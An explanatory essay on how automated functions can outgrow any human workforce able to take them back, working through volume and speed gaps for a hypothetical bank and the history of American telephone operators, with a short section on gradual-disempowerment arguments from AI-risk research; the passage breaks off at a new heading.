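# When an automated function grows beyond what any human workforce could take back

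## What it means for a function to outgrow its human workforce

An automated function is a recurring job, such as screening payments for fraud, that machines do and that people once did or could have done. Sometimes people need to take such a job back because the machine breaks down, it makes errors that nobody can fix quickly, or its owners no longer want to rely on it. Their success depends partly on whether anyone still knows how to do the job and partly on whether people can still manage its size and pace.

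In one hypothetical case, a county archive uses software to read some forty letters a month in an old script, and the last archivist who could read that script has retired. If the software stops working, the archive can send somebody on a course. Letters pile up for a year, and then a person reads forty a month, as before. In a second hypothetical case, a bank once had ten clerks who each checked a hundred payments a day. Software took over the checking, and the bank now handles a million payments a day, a thousand times as many. Even if all ten clerks still worked there and had forgotten nothing, the bank would need ten thousand clerks to check the payments by hand.

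The archive's problem is lost skill, because too few people still know how to do the job. The bank's problem is outgrown capacity, because people know how to do the job but there is far more work than any staff the bank could assemble would get through. Training can restore lost skill, given time and a teacher, but it wouldn't help the bank, whose clerks are already competent. Many functions probably have both problems, since a firm that stops using its clerks has little reason to preserve either their skills or their numbers.

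Lost skill may come back quickly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation whose staff review changes to an important software service while an automated checker does much of the detailed work. When the checker goes down, reviewers without routine practice catch 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent for reviewers who kept practising. But they start rebuilding their skill at once, and within ten of the model's time periods the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers. Even a reviewer who has fully recovered the ability to catch errors can still read only so many changes in a day.

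### Growth in volume and growth in speed

Volume growth means that more items arrive in a given time, and speed growth means that there is less time to respond to each one. The bank has had both. When it settled payments overnight, a clerk had hours to look at a doubtful payment. Now a customer stands at a till and expects an answer within a second or two. If a clerk needs five minutes to check a payment, hiring more clerks won't produce an answer in time.

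A function can outgrow its human workforce in volume or in speed. A bank could in principle hire enough clerks to check a million payments a day, though finding, training and paying them would be difficult. Hiring doesn't help when each payment must be checked faster than a person can do it, and the bank must then either slow the process to a human pace or leave it to machines. Volume and speed often grow together, but a firm's monthly payroll can cover ten times as many employees and still leave the payroll office several days to prepare it.

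### Why automation makes the work grow

Much of this growth comes from automation itself. When clerks checked payments, five minutes of a clerk's time cost more than the bank could earn on a very small payment, so the bank had reason to discourage such payments. Software makes each check nearly free, so the bank can accept payments of any size, and people start to pay for coffee by card. Demand does not always grow this way. A firm with three hundred employees needs three hundred payslips a month however cheap they become. Growth is strongest where a low price creates uses that nobody would have paid for before.

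Sometimes no human workforce ever did a job at its current scale, so the employer has no earlier staffing level to return to. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists "capability-driven automation" as one of seven ways AI changes jobs. The category covers employers who adopt AI for work that was previously hard to automate or that they could only do at a smaller scale.

Then other activities come to depend on the new level. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, describe how this happens inside an organisation. Managers redesign dashboards around the machine's output and cut staff. Procedures for handling exceptions fall out of use, and engineers connect further tools that expect machine-made input. Each step makes it harder to go back, even if the original arrangement was meant as a trial. Shu and Wei also treat delay, like labour, as a cost that competing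 organisations try to reduce, which gives those organisations a reason to increase speed as well as volume. Their account is theoretical, and they name the lack of sector-by-sector evidence as its main limitation, though the steps resemble those that follow when an office replaces its software.

Cost can also discourage an organisation from returning a task to people. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), once an AI system does a task more cheaply than a person, allowing for risk, an organisation that minimises its costs will not hand the task back. This holds only while human costs and organisational constraints stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. New regulation, better-trained people or a rise in the risk from the AI system could change the outcome. Firms do reverse automation, and *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* includes a pathway in which they do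 so because quality has dropped too far. Reversal is probably easiest early on, before the volume has grown and other work relies on the automated function.

### What "resume" can mean

People could not resume the bank's payment checks at the full current volume, because the bank cannot find ten thousand trained clerks by Monday. They might be able to at a reduced volume. If the bank processed only the largest 5 percent of payments and held back the rest, it would need five hundred clerks, and a big bank might find those in other departments. If it processed only the most urgent payments, say a thousand a day for wages and hospital supplies, the original ten clerks would be enough.

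The answer can therefore range from "impossible" to "easy" while the facts about the bank stay the same. People who disagree about whether humans could take back a function may have different versions of it in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about the recovery of a civilisation after a catastrophe. In their account, recovery need not recreate present institutions and technologies, so long as people keep or regain enough capacity for a viable future.

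Demand reduction, which means cutting or slowing the work until people can handle it, is the natural reply to the claim that people could never take a function back. How well it answers the claim depends on who relied on the work that is cut. Holding back 95 percent of payments is a nuisance in a town where shops still take cash, but it closes the shops in a town where they don't. If the trouble is speed, processing fewer payments doesn't give a clerk more time for each one, so customers have to agree to wait five minutes at the till.

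### Why writers on AI care

Much of the recent interest in this question comes from people who study the long-run risks of AI. The best-known argument, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of small steps, without the sudden takeover imagined in most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests, to the extent that they do, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to function, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both forms of influence. It may also pursue a system's existing aims more effectively, including aims that conflict with human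 preferences. Losses in one area then spread, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. In the version of their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they describe the possible result as an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" and regard it as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

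Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the word "irreversible". Outgrowing the human workforce would be one good reason to use that word, because workers gain much less bargaining power by threatening to withdraw their labour if the economy runs at a volume they could not sustain. But Kulveit and colleagues mention scale and speed only in passing and leave open where the thresholds of irreversibility might lie.

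Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend toward disempowerment may branch or reverse. This seems right as a criticism of any forecast that extends a trend in a straight line, but it helps less with outgrown capacity. If a protest movement won a ban on the bank's software, the bank would still be 9,990 clerks short and would handle far fewer payments. The movement's members might want that outcome, but they would need to know about it in advance.

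Several papers from 2026 define more precisely when delegation to AI stops being reversible, mostly in terms of skill. In the most developed of these, *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how capable people are at a task and how much of it they delegate. They assume that learning requires some existing ability and practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. As AI improves, people delegate more and practise less. In the simulations, skill declines moderately until AI reaches about 85 percent of expert human performance, then collapses around that point. When AI is at 90 percent of the expert level, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without it leaves them with 92 percent more skill than they would otherwise have. Regular AI failures also help, because they force people to practise. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, because the evidence supports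 their rates of forgetting but nobody has yet observed the sudden collapse.

They also predict a much harder recovery than the model of software reviewers described earlier. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The difference probably comes from how much skill remains, since in their equations people who have lost nearly all their skill learn almost nothing. Whichever prediction is right, their equations contain no term for the amount of work. If the bank adopted their rule, its ten clerks would stay excellent at checking payments, but there would still be only ten of them. Regular software failures would also be a disruptive way to train them, because a million payments would be waiting.

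*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. Delegation and disuse erode an institution's ability to challenge its AI systems' recommendations, until it passes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding that ability costs more than the institution would rationally spend. Simulated institutions reach this threshold after about 18 years, or about 25 with the usual safeguards. These dates deserve little weight as predictions, because they depend on assumed yearly losses of 8 and 9 percent that Sahoo takes from research on other kinds of organisation. Sahoo also treats a growing ratio of human to machine decision time as a predictor that ability will erode. However, this difference in speed can prevent a return to human work even where ability is intact.

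Dependence gets more attention in work aimed at managers. *When Not to Automate* (2026) uses the term "automation debt" for what happens when a firm automates many steps of a process, each of them safe to automate alone. Dependencies multiply, manual fallbacks (ways for people to do the work when the machine is down) deteriorate, and the cost of reversing the automation compounds. The paper proposes a warning when automated steps account for at least 80 percent of the minutes a process takes, unless a regulation requires a person at some step. Because this measure is a share, a lender that processes a thousand loans and one that processes a million can get the same score. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, requires every delegation to be reversible, meaning the team can reassign the work to people without friction. The team keeps a registry of what it has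 delegated, why, and with what results. The registry's required contents do not include the number of items, although the framework warns that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to ratchet delegation upward.

Shu and Wei come closest to counting the volume of decisions. They measure the weight of a person or machine in a system by combining how often it makes decisions, how much each one matters and how widely each takes effect, so a machine gains weight just by deciding more often. They also point out that a very large number of low-risk actions can add up to a substantial risk of some irreversible loss. However, they compare the authority of machines with that of human institutions and do not ask how many people it would take to make the same decisions.

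Researchers have paid more attention to a related problem, whether people can supervise work they no longer do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while eroding the skills those tasks require. The paper concludes that better tools can amplify oversight, but that nobody has shown it to scale indefinitely. If supervising the work has a limit, doing it by hand must reach its limit much sooner, because checking an item usually takes less time than producing it.

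### Why passing this point is not in itself harmful

A function usually outgrows its workforce because people wanted more of it. Operators could not connect today's phone calls by hand, but callers are no worse off for that. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as disempowered only if they have permanently lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence, delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not meet that standard. People have meaningful influence if, through suitable institutions, they can shape the goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, even if nobody supervises every action. The bank's managers can do all of this without checking a single payment. They can change the rules that the software applies, buy different software or keep a second system ready.

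The harm comes when the machine fails and the smaller, human-run version of the function starts too late or serves too few people. It can also come without any failure, if people want to overrule the machine but switching it off would do too much damage. Shu and Wei ask whether a human institution still has a real ability to interrupt the system, since a person who merely approves its output under time pressure does not control it. A bank with five hundred trained clerks and a plan for which payments to drop is in a stronger position to insist on changes to its software than a bank that cannot run for an hour without it, even if the first bank never has to use the clerks or the plan.

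## How to measure the gap between people and machines

A bank's five hundred trained clerks could take over its payment checks only if they could handle the number of payments that arrive and answer each customer in time. The volume gap is the number of people the work requires divided by the number available. The speed gap is the time a person needs to respond divided by the time the process allows. If either ratio is above 1, people cannot keep up. Hiring more people lowers the volume gap but not the speed gap.

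### Counting the people the work needs

The number of people required is the number of items that arrive each day, multiplied by the handling time (how long one trained person needs for one item) and divided by the productive hours (how long one person spends on items in a working day). If the function runs seven days a week, the result must be multiplied by 7/5, because each person works only five of those days.

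required staff = (items per day × handling time ÷ productive hours per person per day) × 7/5

Suppose the bank receives 1,000,000 payments a day and its clerks have cut each check to 90 seconds. A day's checks then take 90 million seconds, or 25,000 hours. If a clerk manages six productive hours a day, the bank needs about 4,170 clerks at work each day and about 5,830 on the roster. If it has 500 trained clerks, the volume gap is 5,830 divided by 500, or about 12.

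Six hours is a plausible figure for this kind of work. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 review of call centre staffing by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, gives an example schedule in which each employee takes calls for seven hours of a nine-hour day. Planners then add people to cover training, meetings and absence, which the factor of 7/5 leaves out. If a tenth of the bank's clerks are away at any time, the roster rises to about 6,480. Health services plan in much the same way. The World Health Organization's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition* sets a time standard for each part of a health worker's workload and uses those standards to calculate how many staff are needed.

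The handling time is the easiest figure to get wrong. At five minutes a payment, the roster is about 19,440 and the volume gap is 39. Items also vary widely. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies human review in places such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. It compares a ten-page patent application with three claims to a 120-page one with fifty claims and eighty cited references. An average taken from a week of short applications would badly understate the work.

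Naito also splits the handling time into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and responding. Timing only the judging gives too low a figure, since a clerk who refuses a payment also has to explain the refusal to the customer. Naito's condition for real review is that the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time, which Naito calls an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hardly in doubt, but how long a proper review takes is often a matter of opinion.

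### Who counts as available

In the first hours after a failure, only people who can already do the job can take over, and a staff list may overstate their number. Regulators of some dangerous work therefore require recent practice. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and an operator who works fewer must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. If the bank applied a similar rule, it might find that only 200 of its 500 trained clerks qualify, which would make the volume gap 29.

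Over a longer period, the bank can also count the people it could train. Gans and colleagues estimate that hiring and training a call-centre employee takes two or three months, sometimes significantly longer. If the bank could train 1,000 new clerks in three months and everybody stayed, the volume gap would fall to about 4. But many call centres lose more than half their employees in a year, and at that rate over sixty of the original 500 would have left before the new clerks were ready. To maintain enough capability during training, an organisation needs a surplus at the start. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives an example in which training takes four periods to have any effect and a tenth of existing capability disappears in each period. An organisation that needs 100 units of capability throughout would then have to begin with about 137.

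The largest possible denominator is the whole labour force. In a country with 30 million workers, the bank's volume gap would be about 0.0002, which does not help a manager on the morning of a failure. This denominator is useful mainly for identifying extreme cases. A service that handles ten billion items a day, at the same 90 seconds each, would need about 58 million people. That is nearly twice the country's labour force, so no recruitment plan could staff it.

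These denominators can differ by a factor of thousands, so a volume gap needs a date. A headcount alone, such as the official estimate of 200 extra staff after the UK's 2023 flight plan failure, is hard to interpret without knowing how soon those people could start.

A total can also hide a shortage in one role. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that submissions to ICLR, a large AI research conference, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9 percent, so the average load per area chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. When one step of the work needs scarce people, the volume gap should be measured for that step.

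### Backlogs, queues and stored work

On an average day, about 357 of the bank's 500 clerks are at work, and together they check about 86,000 payments. The other 914,000 join the backlog, which reaches 2.7 million after three days. If the software then comes back and can process 1.5 million payments a day, it needs another five and a half days to catch up, because new payments keep arriving, compared with six days if the clerks had checked none.

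Queues can also become long when the volume gap is slightly below 1. The mathematics comes from Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company. According to Heyde's *Erlang, Agner Krarup*, Erlang showed in 1909 that the number of calls in a given interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting events that occur independently at random. In 1917 he worked out how long callers would wait for one of a fixed number of channels and how likely the exchange was to lose a call.

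Call centres still use the Erlang C formula to decide how many people they need in each half-hour. It starts from the offered load, the rate at which calls arrive multiplied by the average time each one takes. Sixty calls an hour at five minutes each make a load of 5, enough to keep five operators talking without a pause. But calls come in bunches, and the time operators spend idle in a quiet spell can't be used to answer later calls. With exactly five operators, the queue would eventually grow beyond any limit.

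Waiting times rise steeply as a team nears full capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and does some tasks by hand. In the standard formula it uses, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 1 at 50 percent of capacity, 4 at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. The wait also lengthens when some tasks take far longer than others, so two teams with the same average handling time can have very different queues.

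Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single worker, which exaggerates the problem for a big workforce, because with hundreds of people on duty somebody usually finishes a call within seconds. Gans and colleagues describe a rule in which the number of spare staff grows with the square root of the load. If an hour of callers' waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of an employee's time, a load of 400 needs about 34 extra people, and the 434 are busy 92 percent of the time. The bank's checks, spread evenly over 24 hours, make a load of about 1,042, for which the rule adds about 54 clerks, or 5 percent. For a small office with a load of 4, it adds three or four people and nearly doubles the staff. Queueing therefore makes little difference to the staffing formula for very large functions if the work arrives evenly, which it rarely does. At one centre that Gans and colleagues describe,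 calls peak in the late morning and again in mid-afternoon, and a manager who staffs for the daily average will have long queues at both times.

These peaks matter less if the work can wait. Gans and colleagues note that a centre can't save an idle employee's time for later, but it can store e-mails and faxes and answer them when staff are free. Teams that answer e-mail can therefore stay busy almost all the time. Storage also helps in a breakdown. If the bank can hold payments for three days and the repair takes two, it may not need any clerks, provided the software has enough spare capacity to clear the backlog afterwards. If the repair takes a week, the bank still needs clerks after three days, and they start with a backlog of three million payments.

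### When a person is too slow

With 1,042 clerks busy around the clock, the bank would finish nearly twelve payments a second, but each customer would still wait 90 seconds. If customers at a till expect an answer within two seconds, the speed gap is 90 divided by 2, or 45, and adding more clerks would not reduce it.

Dividing each check among several people would help a little. Suppose a checker spends 60 of the 90 seconds looking things up, which several people could do at the same time, and the other 30 making a decision that depends on the results. Two people could finish in 60 seconds and six in 40, ignoring the time they need to talk to each other. No number of people could finish in less than 30 seconds, so the speed gap can't fall below 15. Any process has a limit like this when some of its steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

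Experiments on reaction time give a rough lower limit for any human response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button when a bull's-eye pattern appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays in their equipment, and it rose by about half a millisecond for each year of age. The other large studies they list found averages from 233 to 397 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues suspect that computer and software delays explain some of the difference. Part of the reaction time passes before a person starts to move. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* reports brain recordings in which the visual response to an arrow appeared after about 110 milliseconds and the key press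 came at about 265.

The 231-millisecond reaction time comes from people who knew what was coming and had a simple key or button to press. Real decisions take longer, because a person has to notice something unexpected, work out what it means and choose what to do. Using 231 milliseconds to calculate the speed gap for anything more complicated than pressing a button is therefore misleading. Some processes, though, are too fast for people even at that speed. If a process allows ten milliseconds, the speed gap is about 23 for the simplest response. On an electricity grid, where the frequency can leave its safe range within seconds, a person may have time to press a button but not to understand why.

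In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, too late for their criticism to matter. He thought that human slowness could make control of machines ineffective even if the machines were no more intelligent than people.

People can still control a fast process if they make their decisions before it runs. The bank's managers can spend a week deciding that the software must refuse any payment above a certain size from a new account, and the software then applies the rule in milliseconds. They can also slow the process down or halt it. For instance, telling customers that large payments take an hour brings the speed gap for those payments down to 0.025. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the ability to override or shut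 down a robotic system, and adds that a shutdown must be safe for the crew and the vehicle.

People are also slower than machines when they have to stop them. If faulty software approves twelve payments a second and a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice and find the switch, about 7,000 payments will have gone through. The *Taxonomy* quotes a requirement that a warning of failure allow for the time the user needs to adjust to the change in workload, which deals with part of this problem. If no warning can come early enough, another machine may have to respond. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study which found that automation may be better suited to handling failures when time is critical, while a person should take over in most other cases.

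### Why a calm-day estimate is often too low

Most estimates of handling time come from ordinary days, so they may be too low for a day when people have to take work back from a machine. Clerks may have lost the screens that normally show a customer's history, and some haven't checked a payment for years. The estimates can also be too high if the software already handles the easy payments and sends the doubtful ones to people, because clerks then spend longer on each payment than the average payment would need.

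People under pressure may also work faster and do the job less well. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours allowed for each application. After promotion, they searched less, granted more patents and granted patents of lower average validity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers with a long queue sensibly check fewer drafts and spend less time on those they do check, because every minute also delays everything behind it. This result comes from assumptions, not observations of real reviewers, but it fits the patent evidence. So a team can seem to have closed the volume gap when it has only lowered its standards.

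Mistakes then add to the work. If a tenth of the payments return for correction, and a tenth of those return again, and so on, the number of checks rises by about 11 percent. If a fifth return each time, it rises by 25 percent, and the bank's roster goes from 5,830 to about 7,290. Some customers whose payments fail will try again, which adds checks, and others will give up, which reduces them. Gans and colleagues point out that the basic Erlang C formula ignores both retries and customers who give up.

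More cautious reviewing takes more time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models out-of-practice reviewers who catch 21.5 percent of errors and raise false alarms on 5 percent of sound items. With no extra skill, they can catch 50.6 percent by flagging more items as suspicious, but false alarms then rise to 20 percent. A bank with a million payments a day, nearly all of them sound, would have to recheck about 150,000 more payments a day. An estimate of the gap made on a calm day should allow for this extra work, and a drill in which people do the work by hand is probably the best way to find out how much to allow.

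### Does anyone need the full volume?

The main objection to the volume gap is that it counts work that exists only because machines do it. If a clerk's productive hour costs $24, a 90-second check costs 60 cents, and few customers would pay that much extra for a coffee. If people did the checks again, small payments would mostly disappear as customers used cash or ran up a monthly bill, and the bank would need far fewer than 5,830 clerks. On this view, a gap of 12 describes a situation that would never arise.

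Recent evidence suggests that machines do create volume in this way. Naito reports that, among more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), authors who adopted large language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI drafting tools, though a single month's increase could have other causes. If the tools vanished, many such documents would probably never be written, and nobody would have to read them.

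Other activities come to depend on the new volume of work, however it arose. In a 1976 passage that the writer Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that once people have built a computer deeply enough into a structure, they can't take it out without fatally damaging the whole. He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing a computer may be "an irreversible commitment". On his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage and suggested that everything Weizenbaum had written might apply to printing too.

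Kelly is right that this kind of dependence is not new. Nobody could copy out today's newspapers by hand, and people accept that. But newspapers come from many separate presses, which seldom all stop on the same day, whereas thousands of shops may rely on one bank's software.

How much notice people get matters more than how the volume arose. With five years' notice, shops could bring back cash tills and customers could change their habits, so the objection would be largely correct. If the software fails overnight, customers have no other way to pay and higher prices have no time to reduce demand. Even then, some payments could be missed without much harm, but missing others, such as wages, would do a lot of harm.

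An organisation can therefore give a fairer picture by reporting the gap at full volume, at a reduced volume that customers could tolerate for a few weeks, and for urgent items alone. The table does this for the bank, with 500 trained clerks. The lower figure in each range is based on 90 seconds per payment and the higher on five minutes.

| Volume | Payments a day | Required staff | Volume gap | Time allowed | Speed gap |
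|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000,000 | 5,830 to 19,440 | 12 to 39 | 2 seconds | 45 to 150 |
| Reduced: largest 5 percent | 50,000 | 290 to 970 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 1 hour | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Urgent: wages, hospital supplies | 1,000 | 6 to 19 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 8 hours | 0.003 to 0.01 |

The bank can't cope with full volume on either measure, but it copes easily with urgent payments. Better information would help most at the reduced volume, where the bank would manage if each payment took 90 seconds but fail if each took five minutes. The speed gap shrinks at the two lower volumes only because the bank has stopped serving customers at a till.

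Choosing which payments to keep takes work too. Sorting a million payments by hand at five seconds each would take about 320 clerks. The bank instead needs a rule that a simple program, separate from the one that failed, can apply without anyone reading the payments. Naito proposes similar rules for patent offices and journals, which would limit their intake by counting features of each submission without judging its content. Such rules are crude, and one that keeps the largest payments will hold back a small payment for somebody's medicine.

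The figures also go out of date. If the bank's payments grow by 30 percent a year and it still has 500 clerks, the reduced-volume gap of 0.6 passes 1 in about two years. Naito calculates that, at this rate of growth and with no further hiring, the work exceeds the clerks' capacity 2.6 years later if the bank doubles its staff, and 11.4 years later if it permanently cuts the work by 95 percent.

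## Telephone calls and the operators who connected them

Americans made about 5 billion telephone calls in 1902 and nearly 32 billion in 1927. At first, women at switchboards connected almost every call, and telephone companies hired more of them as calls increased. Then AT&T, whose regional companies made up the Bell System and served most American telephones, began to replace the operators with machines, a process it finished in 1978.

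### How an operator connected a call

When a caller lifted the handset, a lamp lit on a switchboard at the local exchange, where the neighbourhood's lines met. An operator plugged her headset into the caller's line and asked for the number. If her board had the line she needed, she connected the two herself. In a city she more often passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other party and completed the connection. Some calls needed a third operator to find a free line between exchanges. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers or helped callers who had the wrong one.

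At busy times, an operator who took callers' requests might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, or one every 12 to 18 seconds. An operator who only completed connections might handle 800 to 1,000, or one about every four seconds. These figures come from a 1947 report by the US Women's Bureau, which the economists Feigenbaum and Gross cite in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021).

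A call that passed through both therefore took 16 to 23 seconds of operators' time. Americans made about 64 million calls a day in 1920, if calls grew evenly between the industry counts of 1917 and 1922. If each operator worked six productive hours a day, five days a week, as in the bank's staffing formula, those calls would have needed 65,000 to 94,000 operators. The 1920 census counted about 134,600 in the telephone industry, as Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

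The difference probably arises because large exchanges kept operators on duty all night, when few people called, and many operators did long-distance or enquiry work. A rate from the busiest hour doesn't account for either. The yearly average, about 175,000 calls per operator, is a better basis for estimating how many operators a country would need.

### Why the machines took so long

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. In its later form, each turn of a dial on the caller's telephone sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they reached the right line. The first commercial exchange of this kind opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. According to Price's *Goodbye, Operator* (2019), the Bell System did not reply to Strowger's offer to sell it the technology. Independent companies bought it instead, often for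 small rural exchanges where they struggled to provide operators around the clock.

AT&T ran its own trials in the early 1900s and found no real saving. Its engineers did not recommend automatic switching until 1917, when they proposed it for local calls in large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, served a population of about 2,000 until June 1978.

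In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) attribute much of the early delay to the number of other activities that relied on operators. City telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which a caller could speak but not dial until AT&T put letters beside the digits on the dial. Operators also timed calls for billing and summoned help in emergencies. To do without operators, the companies had to print new directories, replace handsets, rebuild exchanges, get regulators to approve new prices and teach the public to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross report that some people refused to dial, including the banker J. P. Morgan, for whom the New York Telephone Company laid a special line. They also report that the US Senate passed a resolution in 1930 demanding manual telephones.

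The later delay had more to do with the size of each town. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers. In big cities, operators had to learn more exchange names and more operators handled each call, so a machine saved a great deal of work there but very little in a village. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of the cities outside the largest 500. In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, more than sixty years also passed between the first automatic exchange opening and the last manual one closing, so AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly is unlikely to be the main explanation.

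Price puts more weight on wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert sooner. Before a conversion, the share of employed young women who worked as operators had been growing. AT&T seems to have strained the supply of operators mainly through its own growth.

### The forecast that every woman would become an operator

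People often repeat a forecast that, without automatic switching, every woman in America would have had to become a telephone operator. A search did not find who first made this forecast. The earliest related document it found is an internal AT&T memorandum of 23 May 1930, which Feigenbaum and Gross quote. In it, W. M. Orbach told an assistant to the company's president that if AT&T kept growing at the same rate, it would need most of its pool of possible operators within a few years. Feigenbaum and Gross go further, though not as far as the popular version, and write that AT&T would eventually have had to employ "essentially all of the young women in American cities".

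AT&T stood to benefit from such a forecast. Newspapers reported the jobs lost with each conversion, and a coming shortage of operators would have made the machines look unavoidable. AT&T's interest is a reason to check the forecast, but not to dismiss it.

Orbach's claim looks weak as a count of jobs. In 1930, about 3 million white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 outside the farm population had jobs. AT&T hired mostly from this group, and under 4 percent of them were telephone industry operators. The industry had about 182,000 operators of all ages, 35 percent more than in 1920. At that growth rate, the number of operators would have taken about seventy years to reach 1.5 million, half the size of that group. At the faster rate of the 1910s, it would have taken more than thirty.

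The claim looks more plausible when measured in recruits. Internal AT&T memos reported turnover as high as 40 percent a year, so 182,000 operators could have needed 73,000 replacements annually. That was about a tenth of the white, American-born women in a one-year age group. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of such women born around 1900 worked as operators at some time between 1910 and 1940. AT&T also wanted high-school graduates in good health who lived with their families, and it hired no Black operators until after 1940. If one young woman in four met these standards, which is only a guess, the companies needed 40 percent of those who did each year. Feigenbaum and Gross think that AT&T would have had the same difficulty with a broader pool, but these figures suggest that the difficulty would have come much later.

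We can use the volume measure to test the popular version. In 1920, when operators connected nearly every call, each handled about 175,000 a year. If machines connected 32 percent of calls in 1930, the same as the share of Bell telephones they served, each operator handled about 115,000 that year. Manual switching may have become harder as the network grew, but operators were also doing long-distance and enquiry work for people who now dialled their own local calls. Price's higher count of operators in 1920, 178,000, gives a rate of 132,000 calls each.

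The table uses both rates. The call counts that Feigenbaum and Gross use end in 1937, so the last row assumes that 340 million Americans each make ten calls a day, a guess meant to be generous. The table assumes a labour force of 40 million in 1920, 50 million in 1937 and 170 million today.

| Case | Calls a day | Operators needed | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920, actual operators | 64 million | 134,600 | 0.3 percent |
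| 1937, no machines | 92 million | 190,000 to 290,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 percent |
| Today, no machines | 3.4 billion | 7 to 11 million | 4 to 6 percent |

Even with today's call volume, connecting calls by hand would not take every American woman. At the 1920 rate of calls per operator, each American would have to make about 120 calls a day before a quarter of the population had to work as operators. A quarter of the population is slightly more than the number of American women who now have jobs.

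But the telephone companies could not go back to manual switching at short notice. Price reports that the telecommunications industry employed 1,460 operators in 2019. If they were the only people available, the volume gap would be nearly 5,000 even at the faster rate. A determined government could in principle recruit the 7 million people needed over some years, though this would take one worker in 24 away from other work. Voice calls have therefore outgrown any workforce that could be ready soon, but not the labour force as a whole.

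The answer is different if the function includes every connection that a phone makes for messages, maps and web pages. At a thousand connections per person per day, the country would need about 700 million operators, more than four times its labour force. Speed would also be a problem, because a web page often needs dozens of connections and readers expect it to load within a second or two.

### Whether the companies could have called the operators back

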